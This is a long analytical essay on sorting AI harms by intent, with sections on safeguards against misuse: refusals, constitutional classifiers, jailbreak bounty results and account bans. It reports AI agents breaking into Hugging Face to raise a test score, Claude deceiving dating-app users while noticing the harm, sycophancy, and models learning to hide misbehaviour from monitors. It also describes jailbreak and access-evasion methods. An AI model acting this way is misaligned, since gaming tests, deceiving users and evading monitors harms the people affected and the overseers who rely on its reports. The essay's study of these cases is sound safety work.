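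Someone who uses AI to write a scam email already knows it will hurt somebody, so warnings are useless. Shah and colleagues describe two ways societies prevent deliberate harm. Police can stop a crime before it succeeds, and the threat of prison can deter people from attempting it. AI developers can imitate both. They can limit their most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, monitor how people use their models, and close the accounts of those who abuse them. The fear of prosecution may deter others.

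According to AI Snake Oil, finding malicious users afterwards is much easier than recognising a malicious request on the spot. A request for one brisk note from a director to a clerk reveals little about the user's intent. If one account has asked for 400 such notes on behalf of 400 different companies, investigators have a pattern to examine. They can also compare an account's history with a real attack, which a model cannot do while answering.

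None of these methods would prevent the wrong dose. Closing the patient's account would punish the victim, and threatening to sue would not give the model the correct figure.

Bengio and colleagues warn that action against suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, since a researcher who tests a model's defences may look like a criminal. Excluding someone also requires an account that the developer can close. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't watch what they do. AI may also weaken deterrence by helping criminals avoid detection, though Shah and colleagues think it could also help the police catch them.

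### What to publish

If a hospital discovers that a chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms for a particular medicine, it should tell everyone, in as much detail as possible. Other hospitals can then check their own systems and warn their patients, and hardly anyone could exploit the information.

Suppose a developer discovers a sentence that makes its chatbot help with any fraud. If the developer publishes the sentence before it has a fix, any swindler can use it. The developer should still tell the people who can address the problem, including other companies whose models may have the same weakness, but it has good reason to keep the exact wording from everyone else.

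Governments have faced this problem with nuclear technology. When the United States considered helping other countries protect their weapons, it often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Qi and colleagues add that Chinese and Russian each use one word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*, respectively) for both safety and security, so negotiators had to define which they were discussing. Qi and colleagues worry that a future treaty on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion.

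Software companies commonly keep the details of a weakness private until they have repaired it. This is harder with AI because, as Hoffmann explains, an effective repair may not exist or may cost too much, and a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones. A developer could therefore keep a weakness secret for a long time, and outsiders would not know whether it was still working on a repair.

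Secrecy also makes it harder to check the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published so little about how well they detected malicious users that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of it. But a company can publish a good deal without helping criminals. It could report how many people used a jailbreak, how many attacks succeeded, how much effort they took and how long the repairs took. For security, it could share the exact methods, such as the wording of a jailbreak, only with outside evaluators.

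### Who has to act

The developer and the deployer can take most of the steps needed to prevent a chatbot from giving a wrong dose. The developer can improve the training data and test the model on medical questions. A hospital that offers the chatbot can decide which questions it may answer, connect it to software that checks doses, and have a pharmacist review anything unusual. All of them want the patient to get the right answer, though they may disagree about how much to spend on it.

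The people best placed to prevent harm from the fraudulent email may have nothing to do with AI. The developer can train the model to refuse obvious requests and can close the swindler's account. After that, the email provider can scan the email's link, the company that receives it can require clerks to telephone the director before any urgent transfer, and the bank can hold an unusual payment for a day. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences against misuse at these later points, where attackers use what the model has written. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses have existed for decades and work equally well on emails written by people.

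Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this means the developer earns money from the model while banks, employers and email users pay for much of the protection against it. They think developers should bear some of that cost, but say there is no legal way to make them do so.

Developers also have different incentives to look for the two kinds of problem. A company that finds its model giving wrong doses can correct the errors and sell a better product. But if it builds the best phishing system it can, to see what criminals might do with its model, it may find a danger that it can't remove. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that criminals could use, so it might prefer not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this sort of testing.

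The right safeguard also depends on which party intends harm. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design because the first requires action against users and the second against developers. A rule that makes developers test their own models could reduce misuse, but it would not stop the maker of a nudifying app, whose tests would only confirm that the app works as intended. Hoffmann suggests prohibiting AI systems whose purpose is unacceptable.

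### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because each calls for different safeguards. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, whereas mistakes come from the complexity of the world and structural risks from incentives and culture. In *AI Safety Part I*, slides for a Stanford course, Stamos uses a similar division based on who causes the harm. The question for accidents is "Does the system work correctly?" and the one for misuse is how people are "weaponizing" it.

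The safeguards in the Google DeepMind paper follow from these causes:

- For misuse, the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, limit access, and protect the model's parameters from thieves, who could otherwise remove the other safeguards. They can also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing weak software before criminals find it.
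- For misalignment, developers first try to train a model that does what they want, using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also treat the model as they would an employee who might be a spy, by restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.
- For mistakes, they can make the model more capable, keep it away from decisions with extreme stakes, introduce it in stages, and use a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect. An AI system that controlled cooling in data centres had such a shield, and makers of self-driving cars have used staged introduction.
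- For structural risks, a developer can do much less alone, because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, partly because defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop an accident. This is plausible for some safeguards. For example, a cap on how much money an agent can transfer limits the loss whether a criminal or a misunderstanding caused the transfer.

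But the paper is about harm that affects humanity as a whole, and its claim doesn't apply to the patient. Many defences against misuse work by recognising a suspicious person or request. The patient is honest and the question is innocent, so these defences would not stop the wrong dose.

Shah and colleagues call their four areas neither exclusive nor exhaustive. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own parameters, for instance, and developers would then need safeguards from both areas. Combining their areas with Hoffmann's six mechanisms gives eight causes of harm:

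| Cause of harm | Safeguards that reach it | Safeguards that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: a model gives the wrong dose because it lacks the right one | Accuracy tests, better data, dose-checking software, staged release | Account bans, defences against jailbreaks |
| Misalignment: a model has the right dose but gives another | Better supervision in training, monitoring, limits on what the model can do | Teaching the model more medicine |
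| Failure of human oversight: a pharmacist approves the dose without checking | More time and training, better interfaces, reviews of many decisions together | Tests of the model alone |
| Integration harm: a system works correctly in an unsuitable setting | Consulting the people affected, limits on where deployers use it | Accuracy tests, security measures |
| Misuse: a swindler gets a fraudulent email | Refusals, account monitoring, email scanners, checks on payments, prosecution | Warnings to the user, better medical knowledge |
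| Attack on the system: someone hides a false dose on a web page | Checking against several sources, filtering what an agent reads, limits on its powers | Banning the user, who is the victim |
| Harm by design: a company builds a nudifying app | Prohibition, enforcement against the company | Voluntary tests by the company |
| Structural risk: competition leads every company to test less | Laws, shared standards, agreements between companies | Repairs to a single model |

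Some safeguards protect against both malicious and unintended harm. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though some attacks still get past them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, adds that the same rule often protects against both mistakes and adversaries. Whether it counts as a safety rule or a security rule depends on the risk its writer has in mind, not on its wording.

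Other safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found this tension between alignment and misuse, and safeguards against misuse can also increase unintended harm. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair with ordinary users. Removing harmful knowledge can have similar side effects. If a developer removed everything about poisonous doses, a would-be poisoner would learn less, but the chatbot might also stop recognising when a patient was about to take too much. The developer would need to test for both effects, because a test with simulated poisoners would show only the reduction in misuse.

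## The argument against sorting harms by intent

Choosing a safeguard by the cause of the harm works only if someone can tell who, if anyone, meant harm. Critics of the distinction between malicious and unintended harm think identifying intent is often impossible or irrelevant. Their best objection is that many harms are neither wanted nor innocent, since a company can foresee a harm, not want it, and release the product anyway.

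### Foreseen harm

Lawyers recognize more degrees of fault than "deliberate" and "accidental". A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five, which the table applies to a company whose chatbot gives patients wrong doses. Courts define the terms in more detail, and sometimes differently from one another.

| Degree of fault | What the company knew | Example |
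|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the harm | The company hopes that patients will fall ill |
| Oblique intent | The harm would follow as a side effect | It knows that some patients will get wrong doses, but wants the sales |
| Recklessness | The harm might follow | Its tests suggest a problem with doses, and it releases the chatbot without looking further |
| Negligence | It didn't know, but should have | It never tests the chatbot on medical questions |
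| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | It tests carefully, and the fault appears only with a medicine invented later |

A reckless company knows about a danger and takes the chance, while a negligent one doesn't know because it failed to take reasonable care. If "unintended" means only that nobody wanted the harm, the term covers the last four rows and puts a company that ignored its own test results in the same class as one that tested carefully.

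In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company was already researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because its other evaluations looked good and users who tried it liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

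This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering chatbot, but the company did have a warning. The missing test looks like negligence. Overruling the testers is closer to recklessness, though their vague feeling that something was off is much weaker evidence than a failed test.

American state officials take a harsher view of the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. The states allege that whistleblowers' warnings should have made the company aware of dangers in its products, and that it rushed successive releases with too little testing. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. These allegations range from negligence to something close to intent, so sorting harms into only two classes would hide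 most of what the two sides disagree about.

Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum but counts unclear cases as unintentional, and finds it hard to separate harm by design from integration harm. A shop-scheduling system that makes workers' lives miserable might be either, depending on what the company expected when it bought the system. Hoffmann suggests that later studies use a finer scale.

A middle category for negligence and recklessness would answer much of this objection and help in choosing safeguards. A law that requires testing could change a negligent company's behaviour. A reckless company already has the test results, so the law would also have to give somebody the power to stop the release. But outsiders often could not tell which cases belong in the middle category, because they would need to know who saw which warning and when. Companies could make this much easier by keeping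 dated records of test results and objections, and showing them to investigators after an incident.

### Incentives and competition

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

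Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to argue that talk of accidents and misuse focuses on the last step before the harm. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, so the remedy is a better system or a more careful engineer. In misuse, a person acts with bad motives, so the remedy is to deter or exclude that person. They think that in many situations, changing one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. Another engineer under the same pressure might also have turned off the brake. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

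A structural perspective on risk includes cases where technology works properly and still makes the world more dangerous. According to one account, European railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still argue about how much this mattered. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. The AI would have worked as intended, and perhaps nobody would have wanted a war.

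Ordinary markets create structural risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have too little reason to prevent harms to others, especially when the harms are delayed or hard to trace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a broader argument about society as a whole, that companies, states and individuals could each gain from relying more on AI until the economy and government no longer served people well, even if no AI system schemed to bring this about.

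People who agree that competition causes harm disagree about the competitors' state of mind. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", which would be reckless or worse. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think AI companies may drift towards disaster "not through negligence or malice" but by gradually getting used to warning signs.

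Barkett and colleagues' main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets for years, but managers took each safe flight as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in freezing weather. By then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when others should have had to prove that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. According to the paper, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

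Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. Each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. They also compare companies that design and run their own safety evaluations to Boeing, whose employees did much of the official certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Their cases can't show how often such drift ends in disaster, because they chose well-documented disasters. They also rule out negligence too quickly. A manager can sincerely believe a launch is safe and still be negligent if a careful manager would have listened to the engineers.

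It matters for safeguards whether companies take risks knowingly or drift into them. The threat of a large fine may deter a company that knows it is taking a risk, but will do less to deter one that thinks there is no risk. For the second kind, Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who can delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to collect fresh evidence for each new model.

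The Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone explains that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk, rather than a third class beside malicious and unintended harm. The Uber crash had structural causes and also involved bad engineering decisions. A research group that publishes a powerful model to improve its reputation may be responding to incentives, and a propagandist may then use the model maliciously. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

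On this reading, sorting harms by intent is compatible with looking at structure. Police still have to stop the propagandist, whatever led the research group to publish. But some harms would remain even if nobody were malicious or incompetent, such as a slow transfer of power to AI systems because every country fears falling behind. Shah and colleagues put such harms in a separate category. They say structural harms develop slowly enough for people to counteract them in principle, whereas a mistake does its damage after only a few outputs. That test is useful, but the extra time helps little if nobody has a reason to act first.

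### Who gets the blame

Another commenter on the forum post objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers had probably realised that they were making the car less safe. Krueger (2023) makes this complaint about AI in general in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who developed and released the technology. He objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. After several readers defended the word "accident", Krueger explained that the main problem was using the two words as if they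 covered every case.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Someone who drives with their eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and it is plainly their fault. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also finds the distinction useful when talking to newcomers, who often assume that an AI catastrophe could happen only if somebody wanted one.

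Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind went further and suggested that calling a harm "structural" excuses developers more than calling it an "accident" does. When people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents, they still ask why Boeing didn't deal with the problem. Calling the problem structural makes it sound as though no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think developers only had to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

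One reader proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that AI researchers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was for someone else. He also feared that arguments about developers' psychology would distract people from the AI itself. The five degrees of fault partly avoid this problem, because recklessness in that sense depends on knowing about a danger and going ahead, however careful a person feels. An ignored written warning is better evidence of recklessness than anyone's account of their own state of mind.

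Much of this argument is about what "accident" suggests to different people, as Byrnes noted at the time. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for existential risk, and gave the example of a war in which each side orders its AI to win and the fighting kills everyone. Neither AI malfunctions in this example, and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side a bad actor.

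Calling a harm "misuse" can also shift blame to users, including victims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its court reply, OpenAI attributed his death to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). OpenAI added that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that the company had rushed the model to market without full testing.

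In OpenAI's filing, "misuse" means using the product against the rules. A distressed teenager who breaks a company's rules has little in common with a swindler, and using "malicious use" only for the swindler's conduct distinguishes the two. However, this distinction wouldn't settle who was responsible for the death. The word "unforeseeable" in the filing matters more to that question. If a careful company would have expected some distressed teenagers to get past its protections, the fact that one did is not much of an excuse.

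### Shared technical work

Richard Ngo, who had researched these risks at OpenAI, proposed dropping a related distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment, in a short talk titled *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024). When AI was a tool, a criminal had to direct it at every step, but a criminal with an agent can give one instruction and leave. From then on, the agent may behave exactly like one that chose the crime itself.

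Ngo argues that engineers who try hard to prevent either malicious or unintended harms will do much of the same work. They need to monitor both what users ask for and what models do, and can use much of the same equipment for each. They also need to find rare inputs that make a model suddenly change its behaviour, whether an attacker planted the trigger in training (a backdoor) or the model has been hiding its aims. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, since in both cases an input leads a model to do something bad. Training can overlap too, since a model that firmly declines to break into other people's computers should decline whether a criminal asks or a break-in would help it finish an honest task.

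Ngo thinks the distinction is no better for policy. People usually discuss biological weapons as a problem of terrorists misusing AI, which is a reason to keep powerful models out of public hands. But governments have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a government can get a powerful model anyway. Someone who worries mainly about governments might therefore want open-weight models, so that more people can use them for defence. Ngo suggests speaking of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Ngo says defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

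Ngo's argument is largely right for monitoring and containment. A company that sees an agent copying customers' passwords should stop it before working out whether a person told it to. But Ngo compares two kinds of adversary. A chatbot that gives an honest patient the wrong dose isn't part of any coalition, so the argument gives no reason to treat such mistakes like attacks.

Even when a harm involves an adversary, the next step often depends on whether the user or the model intended it. If the user did, the developer can close the account and perhaps call the police, while the model may need only better refusals. If the model did, closing the account achieves nothing, because everyone else is using the same model. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model on what a monitor catches, which is the obvious fix, may teach it to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

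According to Google DeepMind's paper, misalignment and misuse also differ in where testers should look for them. Misalignment is a property of the model, so testers can in principle find it by examining the model's response to a given input, whereas misuse depends on the context, as with the swindler's email. Ngo's weapons example also supports some kind of sorting, since it shows that the right policy changes with the actor. It is a better argument for describing actors in more detail than for ignoring which of them intend harm.

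### Agents with aims of their own

AI agents have already done serious damage that no person asked for, most notably when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their score on a test. Sorting harms by human intent classes the break-in as unintended, along with mistakes such as a wrong dose. The label is accurate, but the grouping is odd because the agents planned the break-in and worked to carry it out.

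Existing lists of risks have the same problem. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they collected attributed 42% of risks to a decision or action by an AI system and 38% to people. The most common combination was a person intentionally causing harm after a system's release (18%), followed by an AI system causing it unintentionally (14%). An AI system that deliberately pursues a harmful aim fits neither pattern.

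To call this intent, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on what an AI system feels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) offers one that they can test through behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does. The agent was acting to bring about the outcome if another course of action would have suited it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) frames the test as whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed.

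This thought experiment suggests that the Hugging Face agents intended to get a high score but didn't intend the damage to the company. If they had been certain of a perfect score, they would presumably have had no reason to break in. If damage to Hugging Face had been certain whatever they did, they would still have needed to break in to raise their score. If they could tell that their actions would harm Hugging Face, the closest match among the five degrees of fault is oblique intent or recklessness. An agent can therefore be dangerous without aiming to hurt anyone, like a company that wants only the sales.

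The test also applies to designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty when they log off. If the company would remove that feature once it was sure users would stay without it, then the feature's purpose was to keep them.

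Sceptics doubt that words like "intend" fit language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI to earlier attempts to teach apes language, recommends caution with such words. Deception, for example, requires an agent to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth, and an experiment may not establish both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that treating models as if they had beliefs and aims is often a useful way to predict their behaviour. But a change of context can easily change a model's apparent beliefs, and models tend to respond to a described situation by playing a role in it, so a model that threatens someone in a test may be acting out a story.

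Ward's definition of intent avoids questions about inner experience, but a model's apparent intentions can still change from one prompt to the next. When they do, testing them reveals little about how the model will behave in other situations.

Shah and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by asking where the cause of a harm lies. In their sense, a model "knows" about a harm if the reason for it is present in the model or its training and someone could in principle detect it there, even if the model couldn't put it into words. If a model jokes about death to someone at a funeral because nobody had told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake, since the reason lies outside the model. They count it as misalignment when a model praises a bad argument because the user likes it, since that reason lies inside the model. Their definition covers flattery as well as scheming, so it reveals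 little about how cunning a model is, but engineers can use it to decide whether to give the model more information or change the model.

It therefore makes sense to say that an AI system can intend an outcome, as long as this describes its behaviour and doesn't assign guilt. A fine or a prison sentence can't deter a model the way it deters a person. People remain accountable for building the model, releasing it and giving it access to other people's computers. The model's aims matter because a system that works towards a goal may get round a safeguard that would stop a simple error.

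### Whom a safeguard must reach

Despite the unclear cases, Hoffmann keeps the division between intentional and unintentional harm because it helps identify whose behaviour has to change. One of Hoffmann's examples is an insurance company that offers customers a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The chatbot might approve claims that it should have refused.

If customers are tricking the insurer's chatbot with false stories, the insurer could check documents, limit what the chatbot can approve and investigate suspicious accounts. If the model misreads the policy, OpenAI and the insurer can correct the error together. If the model approves claims because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers, more information about the policy won't help, and OpenAI has to change the training.

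Now suppose that the chatbot wrongly refuses valid claims, and that the insurer knows this but leaves it running because it saves money. The insurer might not have wanted the fault, but it has a reason to keep it. Better instructions to customers would be useless, and so would an improved model that the insurer was free not to install. A regulator or a court has to make the insurer's managers act. If every insurer keeps such a fault because honest ones lose business, the regulator has to make them all act at once.

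## How well safeguards against malicious use work

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime may face half a dozen safeguards. The company has a usage policy and identity checks, trains the model to refuse, and runs separate programs that screen requests and answers. Later, investigators may close the account and warn other companies, and a label may mark an image as AI-made. The best of these safeguards have improved a great deal since 2024, but mostly against people who want help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They do much less against ordinary fraud, and most no longer apply once someone can run a model on their own computer.

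### Rules, identity checks and refusals

A usage policy does not prevent misuse by itself, because a scammer can agree to it and then break it. But it gives the company grounds to close an account and defines what engineers should design the other safeguards to block.

Identity and access checks are meant to limit who can use a model and from where. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes many people who got around such checks. Some hid their location, and others bought access from resellers, one of which served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. A group of extortionists stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.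 These cases can't show how many people the checks kept out, because they don't include people who gave up at the first obstacle.

The next safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which works best when a request is openly harmful. An Iranian operator used Claude to build malware and fake login pages for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but even that rate is weak protection against someone who can keep asking. Claude was less consistent when no single request revealed the purpose of the work.

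Ordinary fraud is harder still for a model to recognise. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude wrote the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake profiles talking to at least 25,000 real users. The studio also hired real people to make video calls, which convinced users that the apps were genuine.

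Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. But in a few conversations, including some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

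### Classifiers for the most dangerous requests

Some developers add classifiers, separate programs that identify and block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a scam email.

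The first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that it refused too many requests and cost too much to run. An updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This version needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of queries. A chatbot that receives a billion questions a day would refuse nearly four million more of them at that rate.

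*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computing power. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which examines the question and the answer together. The probe never refuses anything on its own, so it can be wrong quite often. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the computing required.

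The researchers tested each version by offering rewards to people who could make Claude answer eight questions about these weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
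|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer examined together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. This is a strong result, but a single vulnerability is too few to rank the versions with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The reward scheme and the questions also changed partway through the series. In the two-stage version without the probe, the paid testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the scheme later found one, though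 they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may also receive worse advice. Cunningham and colleagues tried two successful attack methods on an ordinary science test, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

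Anthropic's announcement says that the final version refused 0.05% of "harmless queries", down 87% from the first system's 0.38%. But the paper's figure covers every query the system refused. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the share of queries it wrongly refused must be lower than 0.05%. Most of the improvement also came before the new design, since the previous generation in the table had already cut refusals to 0.073%.

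### What the AI Security Institute found

Anthropic tested its own product, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers several companies. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried, but the effort required had risen sharply. Using a publicly known method, an expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system. Another leading system, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

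Progress was much slower elsewhere. Testers usually found it far easier to get help with malicious requests outside biology, even from the same model, and some requests needed no jailbreak at all. Basic methods that anyone could find defeated the safeguards on some recent systems. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences and where it chose to use them.

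In a public competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so companies can't rely on capability improvements alone to make their next models safer.

These tests measured whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it. A successful jailbreak therefore does not show that the answer would enable someone to make a weapon. The institute's data also stop in October 2025, and both models and safeguards have changed since then.

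### A hundred malicious requests in a million

If 100 of every million requests are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When malicious requests are rare, even a small error rate on innocent requests can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

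How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does with them. Closing the accounts behind 10,000 innocent requests would be outrageous, but sending those requests to a second classifier takes only a little computing time. A classifier too inaccurate to justify closing accounts can therefore still work well as a first stage.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 10,000. Anthropic's final system is fairly close to that. It refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. If those included all 100 malicious ones, the other 400 would be innocent. The true share of genuine alarms could be higher or lower, because no company has published a reliable estimate of how many requests are malicious.

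Investigators can do better by looking at whole accounts. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and ten of those accounts send all 100 malicious requests. The company investigates any account that sets off three alarms. All ten malicious accounts will almost certainly reach three, but only about 11 of the 99,990 innocent ones will, if the detector's mistakes are independent. Without any improvement in the detector, about half of the investigated accounts would then be malicious.

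The assumption that a user's false alarms are independent is optimistic. A toxicologist who sets off the detector once will probably do so again, because most of their questions are about poisons. The method also works less well if criminals spread their requests across many accounts. Finally, it depends on each malicious request having a good chance of raising an alarm, and a swindler's polite business email is unlikely to raise one.

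### Closing accounts

Investigators at AI companies find malicious users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers scored each account by how worrying its use of AI was. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

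Hackers seem to have moved on to more dangerous work, such as stealing data from networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they had detailed evidence about, which may not be typical. Looking for obvious experts wouldn't have worked well, because a user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

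AI companies often ban malicious users after their models have helped them. A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours it was asking Claude why. Anthropic closed the accounts it could find, but by then the cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a consultant in Mali who relied on Claude to build a surveillance system for 25 million phones, which could produce a file on any number without a warrant.

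Banned users also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immune defences. The request came through a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but its operator was back within days and then adapted it to send biology questions to rival models with weaker safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code after the operator described the task as a way to avoid excessive refusals.

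The platform's users reached Claude through services that kept no record of their conversations. Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want such services, but investigators can't search for patterns in conversations that nobody stored. Anthropic now thinks that safe access to advanced biology will require companies to keep some data, which would reduce every customer's privacy.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a likely Russian propaganda group that returned after an earlier ban, and notes that more of the people OpenAI caught were using several companies' models. Most had added AI to methods they already used. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a Cambodian operation that ran romance, investment and fake police scams, and this time it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking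 ChatGPT*.

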